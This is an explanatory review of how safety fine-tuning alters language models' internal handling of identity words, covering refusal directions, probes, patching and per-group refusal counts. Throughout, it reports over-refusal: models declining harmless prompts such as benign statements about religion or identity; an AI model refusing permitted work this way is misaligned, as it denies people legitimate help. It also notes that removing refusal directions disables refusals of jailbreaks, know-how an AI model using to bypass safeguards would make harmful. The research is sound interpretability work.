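# How safety fine-tuning changes the way language models process identity words, and how to measure it

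## Identity words, safety fine-tuning and the measurement problem

Identity words name or signal a social group, such as a race, religion, nationality, gender or sexuality. Researchers feed these words to language models and study the numbers the models compute internally to learn how they represent social groups and whether they attach stereotypes to them. Most public chat models have also gone through safety fine-tuning, which trains them to decline or soften harmful or offensive output. This training has made many models cautious about some requests that contain identity words, so researchers may measure that caution instead of the mechanism they wanted to study.

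Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chat model links the word "black" to danger. She runs the model on a few hundred sentences that contain "black", then on the same sentences with "black" replaced by a socially neutral word of similar length and frequency. A distinctive pattern appears inside the model for "black" but barely appears for the neutral word. The pattern could encode race or colour. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) studies this ambiguity directly. The pattern could also reflect learned caution, which might appear just as readily in a prompt about explosives. She can't tell which from the pattern's size. If she reports that the model ties Black people to danger when the pattern reflects caution, she has mistaken an effect of safety training for a stereotype.

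### From text to activations

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers without technical training, puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, roughly 30 to 40 per cent of them word fragments. A common word like "black" normally takes one token. A rarer identity word can break into two or three, in which case no single place in the model holds the whole word.

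For each token the model looks up a list of numbers, the embedding, which starts out the same wherever the token occurs. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, from a dozen in small models to 126 in the largest Llama 3.1. Each layer has an attention step, in which a token's list takes in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward step, which transforms each list on its own. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for studying model internals, write the update as a sum:

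new list = old list + attention output + feed-forward output

An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes for one token at one layer. By the later layers, the activation for "black" in "the voters were black" differs from the one in "the coffee was black" because the earlier words have influenced it. Chat models process text from left to right, so only earlier words can have this effect. In the phrase "black voters", the activation at "black" therefore contains no information about the word "voters".

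Every component adds its output to the same running sum, so one activation can contain information about both race and caution. A simple comparison of two activations measures all the differences between them at once, so it can't separate the effects of race from those of caution.

### Base models, tuned models and how a model learns to refuse

Developers build a chat model in stages. They first train it only to predict the next token in a huge body of text. This stage, called pretraining, produces the base model, which continues text and does not follow instructions, so it may well continue a question with more questions. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on the same prediction task, using instructions paired with good responses. Barolo reports about 13,000 such demonstrations for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, and millions of examples for many current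 systems.

Training on human preferences usually comes next. Annotators rank several answers to the same prompt, a second network learns to predict their rankings, and the model's parameters are adjusted to make highly ranked answers more likely. A shorter method, direct preference optimisation, trains the model on the comparisons without the second network. The result is the tuned model, the chat version that the developer releases.

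Refusal can enter at either stage. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, followed a standard recipe for the supervised stage, fine-tuning three base models on 20,000 ordinary instruction-and-response pairs and 1,000 harmful prompts, each paired with a polite refusal. Adding those 1,000 pairs was enough to make the two larger models refuse more than 90 per cent of harmful test prompts. The models also refused over 20 per cent of harmless prompts that only resemble harmful ones, such as "How to kill a python process".

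Lu and colleagues' explanation is that training a model on one prompt also changes its responses to similar prompts. When a model learns to give response *y* to prompt *x*, the probability of *y* for another prompt *x′* rises roughly in proportion to a similarity *K*(*x′*, *x*), which measures how much a parameter update made for *x* also changes the output on *x′*. They found that this similarity stayed high between harmful prompts and their harmless lookalikes throughout training, so learning to refuse the former also made the model more likely to refuse the latter. In the smallest model, the probability of refusing even a normal prompt, such as a request to describe how a hurricane forms, temporarily reached about 10 per cent. They did not test identity words specifically, but the same reasoning extends to them, because a harmless sentence about a religion shares much of its wording with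 the hateful requests that a model learns to decline.

Preference training can push either way. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, built comparison pairs in which a refusal beats an unsafe answer to a harmful prompt, and a helpful answer beats a refusal of a harmless one. For the open model Apertus they ended up with 5,088 pairs of the kind that favours refusal and 53,184 of the kind that discourages it. How cautious a tuned model becomes depends a good deal on such choices, and the results vary enormously. Neuwinger and colleagues ran base and tuned versions of several small models on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that sound harmful, and recorded the share that each version refused:

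| Model family | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 2.1% | 82.6% |
| Olmo-3 | 3.0% | 52.5% |
| Llama-3.1 | 2.1% | 4.6% |
| Qwen3.5 | 27.9% | 79.8% |

Llama-3.1's refusal rate hardly changes, while Apertus goes from refusing almost no prompts to refusing more than four in five. The Qwen3.5 base model already refuses more than a quarter of the prompts before any chat tuning by its users or by Neuwinger and colleagues. Chat transcripts in its pretraining data are a plausible cause, though the refusal rates alone cannot confirm this. The low refusal rates of the other base models do not necessarily mean that they answered the prompts, because a rambling reply is neither a refusal nor an answer. On XSTest, a similar set of prompts, the automatic judge could score fewer than half of the replies from the Apertus, Olmo-3 and Llama-3.1 base models.

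### Probes, activation patching and steering

Experiments on activations rely mainly on three techniques, and one toy example can illustrate all of them. The example uses two prompts, "My neighbour is Muslim. He prays at the" and "My neighbour is Catholic. He prays at the". A competent model continues the first with "mosque" and the second with "church".

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations. For example, a researcher collects activations from many sentences about Muslim and Catholic neighbours, then fits weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the score *w·h* + *b* is positive for one group's activations *h* and negative for the other's. If the probe then classifies new sentences correctly, the activations contain information that separates the two groups. This does not show that the model uses that information, or that the probe detects religion rather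 than something correlated with it.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in an activation. The researcher copies an activation from one run of the model into another and observes the output. For example, she could replace the activation at "Catholic" in some layer with the activation at "Muslim" from another run. If the model then continues with "mosque", the continuation depended on information in that activation. *Negative Before Positive* (2026), a study of how models process positive and negative sentiment, describes the usual procedure of repeating the swap at every layer to find where it has an effect.

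Steering adds a direction to a model's activations, or subtracts one, while the model runs. The direction *v* is often a difference of means, here the mean activation for the Muslim sentences minus the mean for the Catholic ones. The researcher replaces the activation *h* with *h* + *αv*, where *α* sets the strength, and checks whether "mosque" becomes more likely in a prompt that names no religion.

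All three techniques have the same problem as the opening case. If a tuned model responds more cautiously to "Muslim" than to "Catholic", the probe can sort sentences by caution, the patch can transfer caution from one run to the other, and the steering direction will partly represent caution.

### How safety training distorts an identity-word experiment

The most obvious distortion is that refusals leave no ordinary answer to analyse, and models refuse more often for some identities than for others. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) used sentence openings from BOLD, a public dataset for testing bias in generated text, and varied the identity that the user stated. It reports 706 openings that the model completed for some identities but not others, including the innocuous "Social anarchism has also advocated the conversion". Any model whose answers vary between runs would produce some mixed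 results by chance, so the comparison of refusal rates across identities is stronger evidence than the count of 706. Models can also refuse when the user has not requested anything. In an example from *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a Llama-3-8B variant responded to the sentence "Judaism is my heritage and my identity" by saying that it could not provide a discriminatory response.

In a hypothetical test, a model answers all 100 prompts containing a neutral word, and 20 of the answers mention violence. When an identity word replaces the neutral one, the model refuses 25 of the prompts, including every one that would have led to a violent answer. The refusals remove the answers the researcher needs to measure how strongly the model associates the group with violence. If she counts only the remaining answers, she finds 0 violent ones out of 75 and concludes without good evidence that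 the association is weaker than for the neutral word.

A model can also answer every prompt while its activations carry an added refusal signal. This signal is the part of an activation that lies along the refusal direction, which is roughly the difference between a model's average activations on requests it refuses and on harmless ones. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, produced a similar signal by appending a single harm word, such as "bomb", to 96 prompts. They compared each prompt with the same prompt ending in a paired neutral word, such as "garden", and read the activations at the generation boundary, the last prompt tokens before the answer begins. Different harm words shifted the activations in largely the same direction. In the model they examined most closely, the shift pointed along this shared direction in 95 per cent of held-out test cases.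 Adding the direction to the activations raised refusal in all eight tuned models, and subtracting it lowered refusal.

This evidence is only suggestive for identity words. The words that Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita used to find the direction name things such as weapons and crimes. When the researchers scored a vocabulary of 71,583 words, slurs ranked near the top, but that does not establish how a model reacts to "Muslim" or "gay" in a neutral sentence. They also state that they have not shown that the direction originates in safety training. Each experiment therefore has to measure whether a given identity word triggers a refusal signal in a given model.

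The remaining distortion is that a tuned model may represent the identity word itself differently, or report differently on it. Sun and colleagues found that in ambiguous prompts, tuned Llama 3 models lean towards reading "black" as a colour, while the base model keeps race and colour about equally open. The model doesn't refuse in such cases, and there may be no refusal signal to find. A model's answers can also change separately from its representations. If a tuned model disagrees that one group is more dangerous than another, it has given the answer its training favours, but the association may still be present in its activations.

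Each of these distortions needs its own check. Researchers can find missing answers by counting refusals for each group before any other analysis. To check for an added refusal signal, they have to measure how far the activations lie along the refusal direction, then remove that part and repeat the experiment. To find a changed representation, they need to compare the tuned model with the base model. A full set of answers does not rule out a refusal signal in the activations, and removing that signal will neither recover a declined answer nor make a model that reads "black" as a colour read it as a race. The comparison with the base model picks up all the effects of tuning together but does not separate them.

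### An older case: toxicity classifiers

Text classifiers were mistaking the names of groups for offensive language before chat models existed. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem in a classifier that scores comments for toxicity, defined as rudeness or disrespect likely to make people leave a discussion. The team, at Google's Jigsaw unit, trained the classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages that human raters had labelled. Early versions gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man".

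The cause lay in the training data. The word "gay" appeared in 3 per cent of the toxic comments but in only 0.5 per cent of comments overall. About 9.6 per cent of the comments in the team's test sample were toxic, and with that figure one can work out roughly how likely a comment containing the word was to be toxic:

0.03 × 0.096 ÷ 0.005 ≈ 0.58

So more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic, compared with about one in ten of all comments. For "black", which appeared in 0.7 per cent of toxic comments and 0.6 per cent of all comments, the same calculation gives only 11 per cent. A classifier that raised its score whenever "gay" appeared was right more often than not on this data, which contained too few harmless uses of the word for the classifier to learn to distinguish them from toxic ones.

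Dixon and colleagues responded by adding 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected words harmlessly to the training data. They balanced these by length, because short comments were more often toxic. They trained a control classifier with 4,620 random passages instead, to check whether extra data alone would help. They then tested the classifiers on 77,000 artificial sentences, half of them toxic, made by inserting identity words into templates such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything". For each word, they calculated the gap between its false positive rate and the overall rate, then added up the gaps. The total fell from 74.13 to 52.94 with the targeted passages and rose slightly, to 77.72, with the random ones. Accuracy on ordinary comments barely changed.

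The repair was only partly successful. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) compared an early and a later version of Perspective API, Jigsaw's public toxicity scorer, and found the bias reduced but "not completely eliminated". *SLAyiNG* (2025), which presents a collection of queer slang, tested two more recent classifiers on harmless examples, and they flagged 7.81 and 31.16 per cent as toxic. The classifier with the lower rate is part of the pipeline that filters Dolma, a text corpus for pretraining language models. Such filters can remove some harmless uses of identity words before a base model trains on them, which is one reason not to treat a base model as a neutral starting point.

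Safety fine-tuning can reproduce the same imbalance, with refusal in place of the toxicity label. Neuwinger and colleagues found a version unrelated to identity. In their safety data, almost all short requests were paired with refusals until they added 25,103 short harmless requests with helpful answers. This remedy is similar to the one from 2018, which also took length into account. The problem is harder to diagnose in a chat model, which can give an ordinary answer even when its activations contain a refusal signal, than in a toxicity classifier, which outputs a single score where the error is easy to see. Dixon and colleagues also left a harder problem for future work, which is how to handle words with many uses in different contexts, such as "white vs black".

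## What safety fine-tuning changes inside a model

Whether a model should refuse a request depends on both the action and the object. Asking it to design a bomb is harmful, but asking for the history of bombs or the design of a bicycle is not. Identity words likewise occur both in hateful requests and in ordinary questions about history, religion or family life. Researchers who study what safety fine-tuning changes inside a model have mostly worked with weapons, crimes and insults, and rarely with identity words. Their results still indicate what kind of change to expect around a charged word and where in the model to look for it.

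### Small weight changes that act mainly on unsafe inputs

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, built an artificial language in which they could vary the action and the object separately. Each input contained task tokens, representing the action, and a string of symbols from an artificial grammar, representing the object. Each task was a fixed scheme for replacing each symbol with another, so every input had one correct answer. The researchers labeled some combinations of task and string unsafe. Some kinds of string were unsafe with most tasks and others with only a few, much as "bomb" appears in harmful requests more often than "bicycle".

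A small model first learned the grammar and the tasks. Safety fine-tuning then taught it to answer unsafe combinations with a single "null" token, the counterpart of "I can't help with that", and to carry out the safe ones as before. Jain and colleagues compared three ways of doing this: supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation, and unlearning, which pushes the model away from the unwanted answer. At each layer they averaged the activations for safe inputs and for unsafe inputs, then scored every input by

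τ = distance to the unsafe average − distance to the safe average

A positive score means the input lies closer to the safe average. After safety fine-tuning, the inputs fell into two clusters, with safe inputs scoring positive and unsafe inputs negative. The gap between the clusters was widest in the deeper layers and grew with stronger training. A single direction also came to account for nearly 62 per cent of the variance in the unsafe cluster, compared with 12 per cent for the largest direction in the safe cluster.

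Safety training changed the underlying weights very little. For the last two blocks, the researchers calculated the change, Δ*W*, by subtracting the feed-forward weights before safety training from those after it. The output of Δ*W* pointed mostly in directions that the old weights hardly produced. Δ*W* responded strongly to unsafe inputs and barely to safe ones. When the researchers added it to the old weights in varying amounts, larger amounts moved the clusters further apart and strengthened refusal without making the model worse at handling safe inputs.

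Jain and colleagues found similar clusters in real models when they ran 500 ordinary-language instructions through Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and their chat versions. That comparison isolates the effect of safety training less well than the artificial one, because the chat versions had also gone through instruction training.

If real models followed this pattern exactly, a harmless sentence about Muslims would show almost no trace of safety training. False refusals are evidence that real models don't follow it exactly. The artificial model learned from perfectly consistent labels, and the main results average over all safe inputs. That average could hide problems in the small group of inputs that apply a safe task to a usually unsafe string. Such strings resemble the word "gay" in the Wikipedia data of Dixon and colleagues, where it appeared disproportionately often in toxic comments.

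### Toxic components that stay in place

Safety training doesn't have to teach refusal. It can also teach a model to continue a nasty sentence politely. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied this kind of training in GPT-2 medium, an early OpenAI model with 24 layers. Their analysis uses the fact that the output of a feed-forward step is a weighted sum:

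output = *m*₁*v*₁ + *m*₂*v*₂ + …

Each neuron has a *v*, a fixed list of numbers stored in the weights, and an *m*, a number that the model computes from the current activation. Some of the *v*'s make swear words and insults more likely. To find them, the team trained a toxicity probe on 561,808 labelled comments and selected the 128 *v*'s closest in direction to the probe.

Lee and colleagues then applied direct preference optimisation with 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. On 1,199 prompts chosen to elicit toxic output, the model's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Every set of parameters still had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version (1 would mean an identical direction). The toxic *v*'s had not changed, but their *m*'s had dropped, because slight adjustments throughout the model had moved its activations away from the regions that switch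 the toxic neurons on. When the researchers switched those neurons back on, the toxic output returned.

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), a later re-analysis co-written by Lee, supported half of this account. The team repeated the training on GPT-2 medium and three newer models. Then, in each model as it was before this training, they set only the 256 most toxic neurons to their post-training levels. This reproduced 24 per cent of the reduction in toxicity in GPT-2, 16.5 per cent in Mistral-7B, and about 3 per cent or less in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

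The rest of the drop in toxicity came from small shifts across all the feed-forward neurons, which contradicts the claim that a few neurons account for the effect. Slightly more than half of the neurons moved the activations away from the toxic direction and the others moved them towards it, so the drop was the net result of two large opposing effects. When Yang and colleagues copied over the shifts of every neuron that reduced toxicity, toxicity fell below the trained model's level in GPT-2 and Mistral and came close to it in the other two models. The weights again barely changed, which supports the claim that training bypasses toxic material without deleting it.

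Comparing the weights of a base model and a tuned one will therefore probably show almost nothing, even where their activations differ considerably. Searching for a single "caution neuron" is also unwise. A model that no longer produces a stereotype may still store it, as GPT-2 kept its toxic neurons, although neither team tested stereotypes.

Lee and colleagues were not looking for gender, but when they broke the toxic *v*'s down into a few basic directions, one direction mostly promoted sexual words about women. They attribute this to the dataset and the model. A toxicity direction can therefore contain information about a social group, and a researcher who uses one to study how a model processes words about women should check for this. Lee and colleagues also took their toxicity scores from Perspective API, which has a known bias against harmless uses of identity words.

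### One main direction and several smaller ones

The single dominant direction that Jain and colleagues saw in the unsafe cluster raises the question of whether safety training adds anything besides it. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, looked for additional directions by running the same prompts through a model before and after training. They fitted a linear rule that predicts the new activation from the old one *x*:

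new activation ≈ *Wx* + *b*

If training had changed nothing, *W* would be the identity matrix *I*, which leaves every activation as it is. The difference *W* − *I* therefore describes the change. Singular value decomposition splits this difference into perpendicular directions, ordered by the size of the change along each.

Pan and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct extra training on 1,300 harmful and 1,300 harmless prompts. Many of the harmful prompts were jailbreaks, written to get around a model's refusals. The average harmfulness of the model's answers to jailbreaks, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.65 to 0.05. In the later layers, the largest direction of change predicted with high accuracy whether the model would refuse. Pan and colleagues also traced each direction back to the prompt tokens that contributed most to it. In their worked example, the largest direction depended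 mainly on the harmful subject.

The smaller directions depended on cues that are harmless in themselves. One responded to "imagine", "fictional" and "hypothetical" and made refusal less likely. Another responded to the name ChatGPT, which is common in role-playing jailbreaks, and made refusal more likely. A third responded to a phrase typical of one family of jailbreaks. When the researchers removed that direction, the model stopped refusing that family but still refused the others.

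An identity word could become such a cue if it often accompanies harmful requests in the training data. Removing only the main refusal direction would then leave some of the model's caution about the word in place. Pan and colleagues did not look for a direction tied to identity words. Their starting model had also already been through Meta's safety training, so they measured what a second round added. Anything the model had learned before that round, including how to recognise hateful content, would not appear in *W* − *I*.

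In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied the company's production model Claude 3.5 Haiku after it had finished training. They trained a second network to approximate the model's feed-forward steps with 30 million features, which are units that are active only occasionally and often respond to one recognisable concept. They then traced which features influenced which others.

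They found two connected groups of features. The first responds to particular dangers, such as backdoors in software, and is active mostly on ordinary pretraining-style text. It feeds into the second, which responds to many kinds of harmful request, typically when a user makes one in a conversation with the assistant. Later features lead to the refusal itself. When they extracted features using pretraining data alone, very few concerned refusal. They hypothesized that a model learns about separate kinds of harm in pretraining, and that fine-tuning then connects these to general "harmful request" features. Across 200 harmful prompts, several dozen features regularly contributed to refusals, and they fell into several loose groups. Like the smaller directions in Llama, this suggests that refusal involves more than one yes-or-no signal.

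On this account, a word for a religion might activate a feature for religious hatred, which would then activate the general feature for harmful requests. Lindsey and colleagues did not examine such a case, and they say that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They did test the word "bomb" by artificially increasing the activity of selected features just after Claude had written the word without refusing. Increasing features that respond to bombs in general raised the probability of a refusal to 6 per cent at most. Raising a feature for *making* a bomb to ten times the level it reached later in the same answer activated the harmful-request features and could cause an immediate refusal.

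In this model, the object alone had little effect on the answer, but the object combined with an action had a large one. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, however, found that appending "bomb" to a prompt was enough to shift a model's activations along a shared direction. Both results make sense if a charged word by itself adds some refusal signal, but rarely enough to change the answer.

### What carries over from the base model

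A pattern found in a tuned model may date from pretraining. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base and tuned versions of several models to see which internal structures survive tuning.

The first experiment examined factual knowledge. It used activation patching, which involved copying activations from "The city of Paris is in France" into a false statement such as "The city of Seattle is in France" and recording where this pushed the model towards answering "true". The resulting maps for the base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets. Copying activations from the base model into the tuned one also nearly always worked, but copying in the opposite direction often failed. This suggests that the tuned model still uses the old representations of facts but has also developed new ones.

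The base model's representation of truthfulness also carried over to the tuned model. Du and colleagues built probes from the difference between a model's mean activations on true and false statements. On six test sets, the Llama base model's probe and the tuned model's own probe differed by less than four percentage points in how accurately they classified the tuned model's activations.

The results for refusal were different. The team computed a separate refusal direction for each base and tuned model. They removed each direction while the tuned model processed harmful prompts, then added it while the model processed harmless ones. The table shows the percentage of prompts the tuned model refused.

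| Tuned model | Harmful, no change | Own direction removed | Base direction removed | Harmless, no change | Own direction added | Base direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98 | 1 | 95 | 0 | 100 | 8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98 | 0 | 87 | 2 | 75 | 9 |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B | 85 | 4 | 13 | 3 | 68 | 27 |

In Llama and Gemma, the base model's direction had little influence on the tuned model. Du and colleagues draw the same conclusion for Qwen, but the figures are mixed, because removing the base direction cut refusals from 85 to 13 per cent, nearly as far as removing the tuned model's own direction did. The base direction had more effect on a version of Llama that had only supervised fine-tuning, where adding it raised refusals of harmless prompts from 1 to 85 per cent. Base models also sometimes refuse. The Llama base model refused 21 per cent of the harmful prompts when the researchers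 presented them as a conversation.

A model learns both stereotypes and facts in pretraining, so stereotypes might carry over through fine-tuning much as facts do, while most of the refusal signal would be new. If so, the base model would be a valuable comparison for an identity-word experiment. But the facts in this study concerned cities, numbers, inventors, animals and Spanish vocabulary, which there is no reason for safety training to change. There may be plenty of reason for it to change what a model represents about Muslims, so stereotypes may not carry over as these facts did.

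### How a harmless word becomes a trigger

Lu and colleagues explained false refusals by the similarity between harmful prompts and their harmless lookalikes. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, investigated which parts of a training example cause the problem. One of their examples is a request for help with creating a fake testimonial video, in which actors pose as real customers. Only the deception is harmful, but the training example pairs the whole request with a refusal, including "Can you help me" and "create a video". Xue, Qi and colleagues call these harmless parts refusal triggers.

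GPT-4o removed the harmful content from each training request and kept everything else. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally and securely. GPT-4o also rewrote each trigger at three levels, each further from the original wording. The third-level version of this example was a general question about safely obtaining documents from an office, with no mention of the filing cabinet.

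The main test used a version of Llama 3 that other developers had altered so that it seldom refused. Before fine-tuning, it declined 3.6 per cent of the triggers. After fine-tuning on only harmful requests and refusals, it declined all the triggers and 96 per cent of their most distant rewrites. When the training objective gave harmless examples four times the weight of harmful ones, the model declined 71 per cent of the triggers and 45 per cent of the most distant rewrites. Refusal rates fell as the wording moved further from the training data. In a related experiment on Llama 2, Xue and colleagues found that the ordinary questions the model refused had activations closer to those of the triggers than the questions it answered did.

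To fix this, they paired the triggers with helpful answers. They compared training on 248 of these matched examples with training on about 22,000 general-purpose ones. With the general examples, the retrained Llama 3 refused 96 per cent of a set of school maths problems and almost every prompt in the hard part of OR-Bench. With the matched examples, it refused 1 per cent of the maths problems and 59 per cent of the OR-Bench prompts. The model also became somewhat less safe, as the share of harmful prompts that got past it on one test rose from 1.4 to 8 per cent.

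A model that refuses nearly all maths problems has had far blunter training than any commercial chat model, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often a released model will react to a trigger. The mechanism is more general. Suppose that a safety dataset contains many requests for insulting jokes about Catholics, each with a refusal. Removing the insult leaves a request for a joke about Catholics, and the word "Catholics" is part of the trigger. If the dataset has no harmless requests about Catholics to balance these, little in it teaches the model that the word is harmless. Xue and colleagues did not test identity words, but the imbalance would be the same one that Dixon and colleagues found in toxicity data.

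Safety data may add to the problem because its answers are so repetitive. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the variety of about 100,000 answers from each of three safety datasets and one general dataset in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*. Word entropy was 9.18 bits in the most repetitive safety set and 12.05 in the general data, roughly equivalent to choosing evenly among 580 words and 4,200 words respectively. Only 4.8 per cent of two-word sequences in that safety set were distinct, compared with 20.5 per cent in the general data. The other two safety sets fell between these, at 10.3 and 15.2 per cent.

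The team then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on mixtures with different shares of safety data. False refusals on XSTest rose from 63 per cent with no safety data to 84 per cent at a 40 per cent share and 97 per cent with safety data alone. One of the main directions of variation in the model's activations also moved steadily away from its orientation in the model fine-tuned without safety data. The cosine similarity between the two fell from 1 to 0.85 at a 40 per cent share and to 0.75 with safety data alone.

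There are reasons to be cautious about these figures. A rate of 63 per cent without any safety data is strangely high, and the paper defines the measure as the "precision" of rejecting harmless prompts, which is not the usual way to count false refusals. A direction can also turn without the activations becoming compressed, although Liu and colleagues report that variance along this direction grew too. Better evidence comes from their attempted fix, which added a training penalty when middle-layer activations varied mostly along a few directions. False refusals fell by 35 percentage points, and the model still rejected 98 per cent of unsafe prompts.

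The concentration of variance resembles what Jain and colleagues saw in their unsafe cluster. If it also affects identity words, then words for different groups could have more similar representations in a tuned model than in its base model because they all trigger the same stock refusal. A researcher might then wrongly conclude that the model represents the groups themselves as alike.

### Moral judgements without new categories

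These studies all describe something that training adds or redirects, but a larger study from September 2026 suggests how much training may leave unchanged. In *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) asked whether models group actions into moral categories as people do. They sorted 251,334 human judgements of everyday actions into ten categories, such as care, harm, loyalty and betrayal. They also calculated how typical each action was of its category. A killing, for instance, is a more typical case of harm than a slap.

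The first analysis covered 23 open-weight models with between 0.6 and 235 billion parameters. In 18 of them, the average activations for care and for harm pointed in broadly similar directions, although one would expect opposite ones. The correlation between an action's closeness to the centre of its category and the human ratings was only modest, averaging 0.37 and never exceeding 0.55. Base models, tuned models and safety-filtering models within the same family generally showed similar patterns.

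The training experiment covered only four models, three from the Qwen3 family and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Li and colleagues used direct preference optimisation to teach them the human judgements, and their accuracy on new cases rose to between 69 and 78 per cent. To track the internal categories, the researchers correlated the similarity of each pair of actions in the model's activations with its similarity in the human ratings. This correlation started at about 0.05 and hardly changed, so the models had learned to give the right answers without reorganising the concepts behind them. Training the activations directly to match the human categories raised the correlation to between 0.24 and 0.28 but improved the judgements much less.

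This is compatible with the evidence for new clusters and directions. The correlation measures only how well the model's categories match human ones, and activations can change in many ways that leave the match as poor as before. The researchers also subtracted the average activation before comparing actions, so any shift common to all of them, such as a general increase in caution, would not appear in the result. And they trained the models to judge actions, not to refuse requests. The study does cast doubt on the idea that a model which gives fairer answers must have acquired fairer concepts.

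### Which findings concern identity words

Very little of this evidence involves identity words directly. Lee and colleagues found the gendered direction in GPT-2 by accident and did not follow it up. The clearest direct result is Sun and colleagues' finding on the two readings of "black". The rest of this section extrapolates from evidence about bombs, burglary, swearing, city names and general moral judgements.

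Some of these extrapolations are better supported than others. Identity words can probably become refusal triggers, because this only requires that they appear often in harmful training requests and rarely in harmless ones. The refusal of "Judaism is my heritage and my identity" looks like an example. It is less certain that stereotypes survive tuning as facts do, because safety training targets stereotypes but not facts. The most speculative ideas are that identity words have their own small caution direction and that tuning makes different groups look alike. None of the studies of smaller directions or repetitive safety data tested either idea.

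## Counting refusals for each group before analysing anything else

Before reading any activations, a researcher should measure how often the model answers. She puts every identity word and every matched neutral word into the same set of prompts, then counts the answers, refusals and hedged answers for each word. This takes little effort and doesn't require access to the model's internals. If the model declines most prompts about one group, there are too few answers to study, and she can end the experiment early.

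Every identity word has to be tested in the same prompts because refusal depends heavily on the rest of the prompt. In a public benchmark, a larger share of one group's prompts may be hateful, which raises that group's refusal rate regardless of how the model processes the word. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, which covered 21 open models, corrects for this by weighting each group's refusal rates on toxic and harmless prompts by the shares of those prompts in the whole benchmark. The correction changed rates by up to 1.16 percentage points in Llama-3-8B and 2.16 in Teuken, a European model. Researchers who test every word in every prompt don't need this correction.

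### Answers, refusals and hedged answers

*Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025) gives workable definitions of three types of response. A refusal declines the request and does not carry it out. A hedged answer, which the paper calls a partial refusal, carries out the request but adds a disclaimer, an ethical warning or some refusal language. An answer carries out the request without any of these additions.

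Some replies fit none of these definitions, and how a researcher classifies them can change her result. An example comes from *Dialect vs Demographics*, which found the 706 sentence openings that a model completed for only some users. Prompts in that study began with "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive", the same sentence with "White" or "Singaporean" in place of "Black", or no introduction. Across all 2,201 openings, including those with the same outcome for every user, Gemma 3 12B failed to complete 28.9 per cent for the Black user, 20.7 per cent for the White user, 18.8 per cent for the Singaporean user and 4.5 per cent when the user stated no identity. But about 98 per cent of the failures in the study were requests for clarification, such as for the full prompt. Outright refusals were very rare and followed a different order, with 15 for the White user, 7 for the Black user and 6 for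 the Singaporean user.

The three introductions differ by one word, so the gap between 28.9 and 20.7 per cent is good evidence that the stated race matters. The larger gap between having any introduction and having none is harder to interpret, because the introduction also added a gender, a job and a request for help. The openings were also unfinished sentences, and a model that asks for the rest of a sentence is not obviously being cautious, so clarification requests need to be counted separately.

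One run per prompt may not be enough. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026), a study of models that process images, found that refusals could vary when researchers repeated the same prompt with the same image, and that Gemini's were more consistent than GPT's. If the model's settings allow randomness, the researcher should run each prompt several times and record how many runs end in refusal.

### How unevenly models refuse

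Khorramrouz and Levy tested requests that a model ought to refuse, such as one for an essay on why a group should not hold important jobs. They inserted 41 groups into 800 templates and ran the prompts on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. Among religious groups, all three models refused requests targeting Jews or Muslims most often and those targeting Taoists least often. Mexicans were among the three most-refused nationalities in every model, while Americans, Canadians and French people were among the least refused. Gemini and Llama complied less often with requests targeting transgender people than with those targeting men or women. In GPT-4o, the differences between genders were not statistically significant.

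They then tested 24 combined groups. The refusal rate for a phrase such as "Mexican transgender men" typically fell between the rates for its parts. When a nationality or religion was rarely refused on its own, adding a transgender identity often made refusal much more frequent. GPT-4o refused some combinations more often than the transgender identity alone. Each combined phrase therefore needs its own count, because the rates for single words don't predict its rate well.

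Models also refuse harmless requests at rates that vary with the task and the person named. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, asked 16 open models how various people, such as "a Black person" or "a Muslim person", would classify a text. On average, the models refused 1.4 per cent of the time when judging whether one sentence followed from another, 5.6 per cent when rating politeness and 14.7 per cent when rating offensiveness. Averaged across models, refusals were most common for a Black person (14.7 per cent) and a White person (12.3 per cent), and least common for an able-bodied person (4.2 per cent). The high refusal rate for "White" makes it a poor choice of neutral word in an experiment on "Black".

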